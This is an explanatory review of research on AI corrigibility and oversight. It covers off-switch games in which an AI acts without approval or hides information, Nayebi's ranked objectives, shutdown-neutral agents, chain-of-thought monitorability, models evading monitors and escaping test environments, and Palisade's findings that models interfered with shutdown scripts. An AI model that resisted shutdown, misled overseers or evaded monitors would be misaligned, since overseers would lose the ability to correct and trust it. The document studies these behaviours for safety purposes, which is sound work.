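If the assistant can tell few, some and many bugs apart, it should act immediately when there are many and wait for approval otherwise. When it waits, novices approve and experts refuse, so the payoff is 11/6. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it has to treat them alike. Waiting in both cases would lose 2 points with experts who have many bugs, while acting in both loses only 1 point with experts who have some. The assistant therefore acts in both and waits only when there are few bugs. The payoff falls to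 10/6, and the assistant waits in a third of cases instead of two-thirds.

A designer therefore can't assume that giving the overseer more information, or the AI less, will make the AI ask the overseer more often.

### One more message

The AI could also tell the human what it knows. Garber and colleagues add one round of messages before the AI moves, and each side picks its message from a fixed list. Sending a message carries no penalty, and a longer list never lowers the best payoff.

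If the AI's list is long enough to report any observation it might have, the AI always waits in at least one optimal pair. In the File Deletion Game, it only needs to send one word, "legacy" or "modern". The user can then approve exactly the two good combinations, for a payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, which is more than the 7/4 the AI got by acting without asking. If instead the human can report everything to the AI, the AI never has to wait.

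With shorter lists, an extra message can reduce deference. This table adapts an example from Garber and colleagues. With their numbers, always waiting does exactly as well as the policy that waits less, so the payoffs here are changed to make waiting less strictly better. The AI has written script P, Q or R, the user has one of four machines, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

| User's machine | Script P | Script Q | Script R |
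|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −10 | −2 |
| 2 | −10 | +5 | −2 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | +3 |
| 4 | +5 | +5 | +5 |

The optimal policy changes with the number of messages the AI can choose from:

- With only one possible message, the AI can't tell the user anything. It always waits, and the user approves only on machine 4, for a payoff of 15/12 = 1.25.
- With two possible messages, the AI waits with P and Q, tells the user which of them it has, and runs R without asking. The payoff is 24/12 = 2.
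- With three possible messages, the AI names the script and always waits, for a payoff of 28/12, or about 2.33.

With two messages, an AI that always waited would have to use the same message for R and one of the other scripts, say Q. A user on machine 3 would then refuse R, although it works there, because the message could also mean Q. The payoff would be 23/12, slightly worse than if the AI ran R without asking.

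Garber and colleagues found that giving the human fewer messages can make the AI wait less often for the human's decision. In this model, the dependable remedy is for the AI to report fully. With one more field in a log, the AI's best policy may be to wait more often or less often.

### Waiting as a signal

When an AI waits in some situations and acts in others, the human can learn something from the fact that it is waiting. In the File Deletion Game, a user who knows the AI's policy can infer from its question that the code is modern. With the three scripts and two messages, the AI in effect has three signals, because it can send either message and wait, or it can act. If it always waited, it would have only the two messages.

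A change in what either side knows can change which signal is most useful. More generally, Garber and colleagues explain the results in terms of the sets of states in which the two sides can arrange for the action to happen. In the three-version example, letting the user see the full version number adds a new set, in which the code runs in every case except the one that loses 5. That set requires the AI to wait less, but another new set might require it to wait more.

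Signalling explains only part of why the AI acts without asking. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who decides only from their own observation and infers nothing from being asked. This human makes the same choices as before in both file-deletion examples, so the AI still acts unasked in the same cases. The bug-fixing example doesn't change either. This human may be more realistic, since the best pair of policies is hard to compute even in a game this simple.

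For a human who ignores the signal, better information can also lower the payoff. In this example there are again six equally likely cases:

| User's version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

A user who knows the exact version approves only on version 1, because version 2 averages −0.5. The AI can then do no better than always wait, which gives a payoff of 2/6. A user who knows only whether the version is 3 approves on versions 1 and 2, which together average +0.25. The AI then waits with code A and switches itself off with code B, for a payoff of (1 + 2)/6 = 3/6. An AI that could choose what this user sees would therefore have a reason to hide the exact version. Similarly, the assistants studied by Emmons and colleagues sometimes suppress information to help people choose well.

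The harm comes from ignoring the signal. A user who knew both the exact version and that the AI asks only about code A could safely approve on version 2, and would do at least as well as the less informed user. An overseer therefore benefits from knowing when the AI asks for approval as well as what it asks about.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The AI in these games has exactly the human's goals, can ask the human without penalty, and plays only one round. The human chooses rationally given the information they have and use. Most of these assumptions make deference easier, yet the AI still acts without asking. Each example proves only that an effect can occur, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

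If interrupting the human lowers the payoff, the AI has another reason not to ask. The confident hotel assistant gains only 0.5 by checking with the human, so it should book at once if the interruption lowers the payoff by more than that. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) gives the example of a household robot that checks before picking up each mug. It would take up so much attention that it would be nearly useless.

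They also show how further rounds can undermine the original game's result. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. It proposes the first and the human orders it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that the first action is bad, but 99 rounds remain in which it could propose the second, so it does nothing for a round instead of shutting down. The problem disappears if the human can also answer "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. The robot can then infer from a shutdown order that it has nothing worth staying on for.

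Neth shows how little human error it takes to break the guarantee. Suppose the confident hotel assistant believes that the human's answer is the wrong way round with probability *ε*, through mishearing, lying or self-deception. A good booking is worth 45 on average and a bad one −5, so asking is worth

0.9(1 − *ε*) × 45 − 0.1*ε* × 5 = 40.5 − 41*ε*

Booking at once is worth 40, so the assistant should stop asking once *ε* is above about 1.2 per cent. With *ε* at 2 per cent, it would lose nothing by listening to the answer, but it would book regardless. An AI can therefore value what people tell it and still not obey them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that if the human is only partly rational, the AI will disable its off-switch unless it is uncertain about what the human wants.

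That uncertainty may not last. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot can learn about *U* only from the human's decision. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* similarly objects to relying on uncertainty, because the AI may do better by studying people until it has learned all it can about its goal, after which it has no reason to defer.

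This may do no harm if what the AI has learned is right. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines the case where it is wrong because the programmers made a mistake in the AI's model of human values. In a comment on the post about fragility, Gleave gives the example of an AI convinced that you love vanilla ice cream. It won't change its mind when you ask for chocolate, because it can explain the request as a failure to admit your real taste.

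### Is acting unasked a failure?

By definition, an optimal pair gives the human the highest expected payoff available. A user who cared only about those payoffs and had to choose the AI's policy before the File Deletion Game began would tell it to run legacy code without asking. On this reading, the AI is doing the most helpful thing rather than resisting control, and requiring it to always wait would lower the user's average payoff by 0.75. Gleave takes a similar view of the original game, doubting that strict corrigibility is desirable. An assistant that asks only when it is unsure seems better, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated.

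Garber and colleagues give two reasons for concern. First, knowing when an AI has a motive to avoid shutdown is useful, whether or not shutdown would be good in that case. Second, the payoffs in a model may leave out some of what people care about. For example, the user might want to be asked before any program deletes files, even if asking leads to worse results on average. The payoff table doesn't include that wish, so an AI that maximises the payoff will ignore it.

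In the File Deletion Game, whether the AI should act without asking also depends heavily on its own judgement. Acting without asking changes the outcome only for users on version 1.0, who would refuse if asked. Suppose code that the AI takes for legacy code is really modern with probability *e*, and that modern code makes a user on version 1.0 lose *C* points instead of 5. The AI should still act without asking if 3(1 − *e*) is greater than *C* × *e*, that is, if *e* is below 3/(3 + *C*). With *C* = 5, the AI could be wrong more than a third of the time and still do better by not asking. If modern code wiped the disk and made the user lose 500 points, asking would be better at any error rate above 0.6 per cent.

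The user can't check that error rate because they can't see the type of code. The AI decides whether to ask based on its own estimate. Neth makes the same point about the hotel assistant. Its refusal to defer looks sensible if its beliefs are reasonable and alarming if they aren't, but the off-switch was supposed to protect people even if those beliefs were wrong. A single mistake may also be irreversible.

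The case for letting an AI act unasked is therefore good when mistakes do little harm, can be reversed and are visible afterwards, because the overseer can then measure how often the AI is wrong, but it is weak when the AI could delete the only copy of a database. Full reporting would remove the conflict in the model, but an agent that has read thousands of files can't fit everything relevant into a message the engineer has time to read. A designer who wants the agent to wait anyway has to give it a reason beyond the shared payoff, as Nayebi (2025) does in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* for an adapted version of this game.

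## Can obedience to shutdown be guaranteed whatever the overseer sees?

An AI that waits for the overseer only because waiting has the higher expected payoff will act alone whenever acting alone has the higher one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead gives the AI a separate reward for waiting, large enough to outweigh anything it could gain by acting alone. Nayebi proves that, under certain assumptions, this AI always waits for the human's decision, whatever either of them can see, but the proof doesn't cover whether the human decides well.

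### What goes wrong with a single reward

Nayebi starts with an impossibility result for agents that maximise one stream of reward and see only part of their environment. The environment contains:

- An off action, after which the agent earns nothing for ever.
- A tampering action, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest genuine reward.
- Catastrophic states, which people consider bad but which still bring the agent a reward.

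Suppose the highest genuine reward is 1 per step and the agent's discount factor is 0.9, so each step of delay cuts a reward's value by 10 per cent. Genuine work is then worth at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Switching off is worth 0, and tampering that yields a constant reward of 2.1 per step is worth 21. The agent therefore prefers tampering to work, and work to switching off. In some environments of this kind, the best plan also leads through a catastrophic state with near certainty, so no single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every such environment.

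The agent tampers because nothing in the reward favours stopping. Its limited view is not the cause, since tampering has the highest value whatever the agent believes about the state. Nayebi adds terms that favour stopping. The total is still a single number, but according to the 2026 workshop version of the paper, the weights make the safety terms outweigh the task. The later theorems also cap every reward, which rules out a tampering action with a reward more than twice the maximum.

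### Five ranked objectives

The setting is Garber and colleagues' off-switch game, except that the AI can also send the human a message. The AI maximises a weighted sum of five scores. The weights in this table are invented, on the assumption that task payoffs lie between −5 and 5.

| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting unasked or switching itself off | 50 |
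| Keep the switch working | 0 if the AI's move doesn't change the chance that the switch works, down to −1 if it does | 35 |
| Be truthful | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 30 |
| Limit impact | 0 for no side effects, down to −1 | 25 |
| Do the task | The task payoff | 1 |

The impact score measures how much the AI's action changes how well a varied set of other goals could be achieved. One such goal could be keeping the power supply on.

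An AI that waits leaves the switch alone, so it scores at least 50 − 30 − 25 − 5 = −10, even if it lies, has the largest possible side effects and gets the worst task payoff. An AI that acts without asking scores at most −50 + 30 + 5 = −15, even if everything else goes perfectly. Waiting therefore always scores at least 5 points higher.

The same comparison gives the general conditions on the weights. Let *w*₁ to *w*₅ be the weights in order, *B* the largest size of a task payoff, and *c* the smallest impact penalty above zero (0.5 in this example). Each weight must be larger than the next, and

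*w*₁ > *w*₃ + *w*₄/2 + *Bw*₅

*w*₃ > *w*₄/2 + *Bw*₅

*w*₄ > (2*B*/*c*) × *w*₅

The first condition makes waiting better than acting, the second makes telling the truth better than lying, and the third makes avoiding side effects better than any gain on the task.

The figures −10 and −15 don't depend on what the human sees, what the AI sees or how the human answers. The AI therefore defers whatever information each of them has, even if the human makes mistakes. In Garber and colleagues' examples, better information for the human could make the AI wait less often. That can't happen here, because the most the AI could gain on the task is too small to change whether it defers.

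This need not make the human worse off. Once the AI is waiting, being truthful and avoiding side effects, it chooses the message with the highest expected task payoff. In the File Deletion Game, it would tell the user whether the code is legacy or modern, which gives a higher payoff than acting without being asked.

The theorem proves that the AI waits for an answer. The game assumes that a stop order then takes effect, so the guarantee doesn't cover a command link that loses messages.

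### Objectives learned imperfectly

Developers would have to train an AI to have these objectives, and training is never exact. Nayebi calls it a failure if the AI acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has avoidable side effects, and proves that

probability of failure ≤ *ε* × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

Here *ε* is the planning error plus four times the model error. The planning error is how far the AI's policy falls short of the best one. The model error is the largest gap, in any situation, between the AI's learned score and the true score. Each Δ is the smallest amount by which one kind of failure lowers the true score. With the weights above, Δ is 5 points for not waiting, 25 for lying and 2.5 for side effects.

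The proof relies on failures losing points. If the AI's policy scores within 0.05 points of the best policy on average, it can fail to wait at most 1 per cent of the time, because each such failure loses at least 5 points. The limits are 0.2 per cent for lying and 2 per cent for side effects, so the total failure rate is at most 3.2 per cent.

An obvious objection is that the best policy will naturally defer if designers give deference enough weight in the objective, and that the hard part is getting an AI to learn that objective. Nayebi largely accepts this, and describes what remains as the ordinary machine-learning problem of estimating each score accurately. The 2026 version adds that the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

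That remaining problem is harder than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract refers to mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any situation. An AI could do well on average and still fail to recognise one unusual case in which it should wait. Small errors also matter because the weights multiply them. An error of 0.001 in the learned deference score changes the total by 0.05, which alone raises the bound on failures to 12.8 per cent.

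The measurements Nayebi suggests also do not closely match the objectives. For deference, Nayebi suggests using the probability that a language model assigns to the symbol that ends its output. But the database agent could end its output while a script it had started kept deleting records.

Telling a model that shutdown takes priority doesn't guarantee obedience either. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the next request would run a shutdown script. Grok 4 still avoided shutdown in 2 per cent of runs when instructed that allowing it took priority over everything else.

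### Many rounds

Nayebi extends the result to games with many rounds, in which the AI can also start sub-agents. The extension assumes that every sub-agent inherits the same five objectives. If the AI has learned and planned without error, it does not fail in any round. Errors make the guarantee much weaker.

In a longer game, one unapproved action could change the scores in every later round. The proof rules this out by requiring each margin Δ to be larger than 2*Sγ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the discount factor and *S* is the largest possible score in a round. With the weights in the table, *S* is 145 and the smallest margin is 2.5, so *γ* would have to be below 0.009.

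Other weights allow a higher discount factor, but *γ* must still be below 0.1, because the first four weights must add up to more than 4.5 times the impact weight *w*₄, and the margin for side effects is always below *w*₄. Nayebi gives a limit of 1/3 in the most favourable case by raising *w*₄ while keeping the larger weights fixed, which the ranking doesn't allow. An agent with *γ* below 0.1 gives almost no weight to anything beyond the next step. For more patient agents, the paper relies on clipping rewards to limit what later rounds can contribute.

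The bound on failures also contains the factor 1 + 1/*γ* + 1/*γ*² + …, with one term for each round. At *γ* = 0.1 this factor is about 11,000 for five rounds and 1.1 billion for ten, so even a tiny error makes the bound useless. The factor grows because discounting gives a failure in a late round very little weight in the score.

The guarantee that the human benefits is even weaker, because it applies only if the expected task payoff in every safe round is at least the largest possible payoff. Every safe round would therefore have to yield that maximum, and the formula then allows no error.

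### Checking an agent after an attack

If an attacker changed an AI's objectives, someone would have to check whether the altered agent would ever misbehave. Nayebi proves that no method can do this for every agent. The proof uses the halting problem, the result that no program can determine whether every other program will finish. For any program, we can build an agent that runs it and misbehaves once the program finishes. A method that could always tell whether an agent will ever misbehave could therefore also tell whether any program will finish, which is impossible.

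This rules out a checker that works for all agents and for all time. Designers can still build a particular agent in a verifiable form, and they can check any agent for a limited number of steps. The limited check simulates the agent repeatedly and counts how often it misbehaves, which Nayebi proves takes only polynomial time. The agent's owner can let an inspector confirm the result without revealing the agent's internals or its users' data.

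But the test in the proof passes an agent if its estimated rate of misbehaviour is below a quarter, so it would usually pass one that misbehaves in a tenth of its runs. Rare misbehaviour takes many more simulations to find. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing misbehaviour that happens once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs and a realistic simulation of the agent's surroundings.

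A limited check is more useful if the agent's access expires. If the database agent's access ends after 1,000 calls and the agent can't extend it, a check of 1,000 calls covers everything it can do with that access.

### What the AI believes and what it leaves out

The scores for the switch and for side effects depend on the AI's own beliefs. The AI compares its estimate of the chance that the switch will work after its move with its estimate of the chance if it had done nothing. If the database agent doesn't realise that closing a network port will cut off the stop command, it loses no points for closing the port.

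In the 2026 version, Nayebi replies that the environment determines what would happen if the AI did nothing, so the AI can't shift that baseline to suit itself. Monitors separate from the AI could estimate that baseline. But the AI would still estimate what happens after its own move, so the monitors would need to check that estimate too.

The 2025 version of the switch score counts any state that follows a stop order as an off state, so the switch works by definition and the score can never fall below zero. The 2026 version counts a state as off only if the agent in it is off, so the score can fall below zero. But the newer score penalises changes in either direction, so an agent would lose points for repairing a switch it found broken, although Soares and colleagues wanted corrigible agents to make such repairs.

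Truthful messages may also tell the human too little. An AI that sends no message gets the full score for truthfulness because it has said nothing false. Its only reason to volunteer information is the task payoff, which has the smallest weight. If that payoff is exactly what the human wants, the AI will usually inform them. But if it rewards the database agent for finishing the job, the agent does better by saying "the copy is complete" than "the copy is complete but there is no backup", since both are true and the first is more likely to get the deletion approved.

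Nayebi replies that the impact score blocks true statements that mislead people into doing something irreversible. This works if the AI recognises that the deletion is irreversible. But the penalty depends on what the deletion does, regardless of how well the human understood it, so it would be the same for a deletion that a fully informed engineer had approved.

### Where the overseer's sight matters

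If the AI always waits, the outcome depends on the human's decision. Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown instructable if it is obedient, ensures that the human is vigilant, and is cautious. The human's information matters for vigilance, which again means requesting shutdown whenever stopping is better given what the human knows. Caution means that shutting down has an expected value of at least zero for the human.

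The proof that a shutdown instructable agent doesn't leave the human worse off than the neutral level of zero has three steps:

1. Take any report after which stopping is better on average. The vigilant human requests shutdown and the obedient agent stops, so the human gets the value of stopping.
2. After any other report, the expected outcome is at least as good as stopping.
3. Averaged over all reports, the outcome is therefore at least as good as always stopping, and caution makes that at least zero.

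Among obedience, caution and vigilance, only vigilance depends on what is reported to the human, because it compares stopping with continuing after each report the human might receive. Obedience concerns what happens once someone has requested shutdown, for whatever reason, and caution concerns the average value of stopping.

If the reports carry no information, comparing stopping with continuing gives the same answer every time. Even a vigilant human can do no better than to stop everything or stop nothing, depending on which is better on average. The system would still obey any order, but the orders would no longer depend on what it is doing.

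The earlier example of an AI agent that proposes jobs shows the effect. Nine in ten jobs gain 1 point, one in ten loses 20, and a stopped job scores 0. The agent obeys every order in every row of this table.

| What the overseer knows | What the overseer does | Vigilant? | Average score per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which jobs are harmful | Stops the harmful ones | Yes | 0.90 |
| Only the overall odds | Stops every job | Yes | 0 |
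| Nothing, and assumes the jobs are harmless | Stops none | No | −1.10 |
| Reports that are wrong 90 per cent of the time, but which the overseer trusts | Stops the jobs reported as harmful | No | −1.71 |

Carey and Everitt's theorem still holds in the second row, since a score of zero is no worse than neutral. But the overseer could have got the same result by never starting the agent. An overseer who can't see individual jobs must know that the jobs do harm on average to score even zero. In the last two rows, the overseer loses even though the agent obeys perfectly.

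Nayebi uses two small games to prove that neither corrigibility nor benefit to the human implies the other. In the first, acting is worth −2, stopping is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The AI waits, tells the truth and does as the human says, so the human ends up with −2. In the second, acting always has a small positive value. The AI disables the off switch and acts, which benefits the human but violates the criteria for corrigibility.

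Nayebi also proves that the AI with five objectives benefits the human if the human is vigilant and shutting down does no harm. That proof assumes vigilance, whereas Carey and Everitt require the agent to ensure it. By their definition, a database agent that obeys every order is still not shutdown instructable if its false log entry, whether a lie or a mistake, leads the engineer to approve a harmful deletion.

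*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) divides the work in a similar way. It modifies an agent's goal so that the agent accepts shutdown, but it relies on the designer's original goal to keep the human informed and make shutdown harmless.

### How strict vigilance has to be

Carey and Everitt require vigilance with probability 1, and they prove that no weaker requirement would keep the human fully in control. An agent is non-obstructive if, after any change in the human's values and the resulting change in behaviour, the human still does at least as well as if the agent had shut down. Provided the change doesn't itself make the human less vigilant, an agent is non-obstructive in every case if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

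The chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user orders fails the test because, if the user came to value simply being obeyed, the expected result would be −1, compared with 0 for shutting down.

Even a fully vigilant human may allow some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. The human has no reason to stop it as long as the overall result is better than if it were shut down.

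Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their conditions require constant supervision, which may be impractical. They also propose an algorithm that maximises a reward subject to the three conditions, but checking vigilance and caution requires knowing what the human truly values. A designer who knew that could build an AI to pursue those values directly and would need a stop button much less. To get closer to vigilance, they suggest training agents to explain the consequences of their plans, having AI advisers debate those plans, and looking for signs of lying inside the model. All of these would improve the human's information without changing how the button works.

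### Agents that are neutral about when they stop

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) aims to remove the motive to resist shutdown instead of outweighing it. It proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of action that last equally long. Such an agent prefers a good hour's work to a bad one, but has no preference between running for one hour and running for two. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent maximises its expected score while ignoring how likely it is to run for each length of time.

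Suppose an agent earns 4 points if someone shuts it down early and 10 if it runs for longer, and the two outcomes are equally likely. It could give up 1 point in either case to raise the chance of the longer run to 90 per cent. An ordinary agent would do this, because its expected score rises from 7 to 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4. A neutral agent compares 4 with 3 and 10 with 9, and does not interfere with the shutdown because it would lose a point in either case.

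In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues designed a reward to train this behaviour. The agent repeats a task many times, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing the same run length. It earns the most reward by varying the length at random and working as well as it can within each length.

*Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* reports a test of this reward on two small language models. In the test questions, a model could give up some points to delay its shutdown, as in the example. Training cut the average probability of doing so from 62 to 30 per cent for a Qwen model and from 42 to 23 per cent for a Llama model. The motive was therefore weaker but still present, and the models chose between described options rather than facing a real shutdown.

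A neutral agent won't make sacrifices to mislead its overseer about when to stop it. But the proposal doesn't require the agent to keep the overseer informed, and the agent may still mislead the overseer when it loses nothing by doing so. It might also start sub-agents that resist shutdown. The training method's developers concede that neutrality doesn't rule this out, though they expect such an agent wouldn't go to any trouble to hide its sub-agents.

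Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful, because running for longer is often the right thing to do. If a short run collects 1 coin and a long run collects 100, a neutral agent that chooses between them at random averages 50.5 coins. Supporters answer that an agent that firmly prefers the longer run might resist shutdown.

### Choosing when to ask and when to look

Nayebi's AI asks every time, which takes up a lot of human attention. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study an AI that learns when to ask. An existing agent, left unchanged, proposes an action at every step. A control layer around it chooses whether to act on the proposal or ask, and at the same time the human chooses whether to trust it or look more closely. If the AI asks and the human looks, the human can change the action or shut the agent down. Otherwise, the proposal goes ahead.

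Their main theorem concerns a switch from asking to acting alone in one state. If the switch doesn't make the AI worse off, it doesn't make the human worse off either, provided that two conditions hold:

- The game is a Markov potential game. This means that one shared function tracks both players' incentives: whenever either player alone changes policy, that player's value changes by exactly as much as the function does.
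- The human gains nothing from being asked, apart from what the shared function already counts.

The first condition ensures that a switch that doesn't make the AI worse off can't lower the shared function. The human's value changes by the change in that function plus the change in a separate term. The second condition prevents that term from falling, so the switch can't make the human worse off either.

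The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the AI and the human the same reward, but Overman and Bayati say this makes the theorem trivial. They also prove a weaker version for players whose values differ by at most *δ*. If the AI gains more than 2*δ* by acting alone, the human gains too.

They tested the approach in a grid world where an AI had learned efficient routes before lava appeared on them. Both players lost 50 points for each step into lava and 0.1 each time the AI asked or the human looked. The share of unsafe steps fell from about 15 per cent to zero, while asking and looking fell from about half of all steps to 28 per cent. When the human intervened, the program picked a random safe move, so the human didn't need to know the way to the goal.

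The human did need to know where the lava was. The model assumes that both players see the state exactly, so it covers an overseer with little time but not one with poor reports. It also gives the human no way to override the AI when the AI decides to act alone. Overman and Bayati chose this to represent settings where forced intervention is impossible or impractical. As a result, safety depends on the AI's willingness to ask. In a second test, language models played both the AI and the human on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Tests with human overseers have yet to be done.

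## How well can people see and stop today's AI agents?

An overseer of an AI agent gets information mainly from a record of the agent's actions and from its chain of thought, the text in which the agent reasons before it acts. Few people have time to read all of this, so companies often have a second AI model read it first, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This monitor blocks a suspicious action or alerts a person.

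AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well someone can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability resembles observability in control theory, but researchers have to measure it by experiment because they have no equations for an AI agent.

For AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, researchers interviewed 25 experts and concluded that existing oversight methods largely worked as of May 2026. They also listed more than twenty ways those methods could stop working. Jordan Taylor, one of the researchers, added a personal view that people can usually catch AIs that deliberately do bad things.

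*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that by December many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Thinking without writing

A monitor can learn a plan from an agent's chain of thought only if the agent writes the plan there. Suppose the database agent wants to hide a failed backup, and doing so takes many steps of reasoning. If the agent has to write those steps down to work through them, it will leave evidence in its chain of thought, but if it can reason without writing, it may leave none.

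AISI therefore tests how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. It expresses the difficulty as the time a strong competition student would need. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the main results of this and two other tests:

| Property | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problems solved without written working | About 6 minutes of a student's time | About 40 minutes (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra) |
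| Leaving specified content out of written reasoning when told to | Less able | More able, but rarely for tens of thousands of words |
| Attempts to leave a weakly protected test environment that succeeded without an alert | Under 15% | 45% (Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2) |

The 40-minute figure is an estimate. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a wider set of tasks, put it at probably 15 to 40 minutes and gave AISI's estimate as 30. Even the low end is well above what the same researchers had forecast. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

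For the last row of the table, AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. The monitor saw only the model's actions, not its reasoning. The 45 per cent excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try, so about 16 per cent of all runs ended in an escape that the monitor missed.

The earlier example of an agent that proposes jobs shows how much such a change could matter. Nine in ten jobs gain 1 point and one in ten loses 20. If a monitor raises no false alarms but misses a share *m* of the harmful jobs, the average score is 0.9 − 2*m*. With 15 per cent missed, the override is worth 0.60 points per job. With 45 per cent missed, the average score is zero, which the overseer could also get by stopping every job, so a monitor can catch more than half of the harmful jobs and still be useless. The payoffs are invented, and a test environment doesn't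 show how often deployed agents misbehave.

### Why models are becoming harder to monitor

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, helped lead a study of the causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026). It examined how well models reason without writing and how well they can control what they write. Models that predicted text better after their initial training also reasoned better without writing, as did models with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and training on text from other models could both increase models' control over what they write.

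Developers use most of these methods to make models more capable, so they can't easily give them up. Pachocki and colleagues call the two properties imperfect proxies for monitorability, since a model that could hide its reasoning might not do so. They still expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

OpenAI also directly measured how easily GPT-6 Astra can be monitored. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes one test that gave a monitor only the inputs and the chain of thought, then counted how much of the misbehaviour the monitor caught. Astra's chain of thought contained less incriminating information than those of earlier models, even though OpenAI's standard tests include conditions in which nobody encourages the model to evade its monitor.

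At the same time, Astra seemed to behave better. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. That is good news if the flags are equally reliable for both models, but if a model becomes harder to monitor, some of the fall may come from missed cases. Suppose one model misbehaves 100 times and the monitor misses 10 per cent of cases, while another misbehaves 50 times and the monitor misses 20 per cent. The number of flags falls from 90 to 40, but the monitor misses ten cases with each model.

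Testing is also becoming less informative. In 96 per cent of runs in one set of pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, so an overseer who tells agents about a monitor may learn less from it.

### What still works

Earlier research gave more reason for optimism. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several leading AI companies and AISI, described models' written reasoning as a unique but possibly fragile opportunity for safety. A few months later, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that monitors given the chain of thought did better than those given only actions.

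In March 2026, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, a study by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere, reported another encouraging result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning only 2.7 per cent of the time, compared with 61.9 per cent for its final answers. AISI's December findings are consistent with this result for that model, but they make it a poor guide to newer models.

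Several methods from the earlier research could still help. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors caught more when they had more computing time, and when they could ask the model follow-up questions and read its reasoning about them. A company can also use a smaller model that reasons at length instead of an equally capable larger model that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but takes more computing power to run.

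Monitoring also works better when misbehaviour is complicated. In AISI's tests, monitors caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions. Models also had difficulty keeping specified content out of very long reasoning. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, so it expects the risk of evasion to be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Deleting a database is one of those tasks, so the engineer would do better to rely on a gateway that blocks the deletion without a confirmed backup than on a monitor that looks for bad intentions.

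Researchers disagree about how alarming the trend is. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called Astra's ability to solve hard maths problems without writing out its reasoning "extremely concerning" (TNW, 2026). Pachocki replied that confused reporting could start a race towards models that nobody can monitor. AISI says monitoring is still useful, but that nothing suggests the trend will reverse by itself.

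### Do models obey a stop command?

An overseer's order to stop an agent may go through the agent itself, for example as a message telling it to let the machine shut down. For *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models obey such orders. In that experiment, which used the maths problems mentioned earlier, Grok 4 occasionally avoided shutdown even when clearly told that allowing it took priority.

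The model can control the computer it works on, and the shutdown would leave its series of problems unfinished. The researchers count how often it interferes with the shutdown to keep working.

In Palisade's first results, OpenAI's o3 interfered with shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 with one. Later tests covered more models, and the rate reached 97 per cent in the worst combination of model and instructions. Wording that suggested a threat to the model's survival affected the results. Models also obeyed an order to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, the text a developer uses to set up a model, than when it was in the user's message. This is worrying because developers usually put their standing rules in the system prompt.

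In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind disputed this reading of the results, arguing that the models were trying too hard to finish a task rather than trying to survive. They argued that the instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted, and that the models weren't clearly told which came first. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the models that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

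That is a good argument against reading a wish for survival into the results, but it is less reassuring about overrides. An agent always has a task when someone stops it, so every shutdown involves a conflict between finishing and stopping. The overseer may also be in a hurry and give a less clear order than a researcher would. Even if a model complies in all 100 test runs, it could still resist in up to about 3 per cent of cases.

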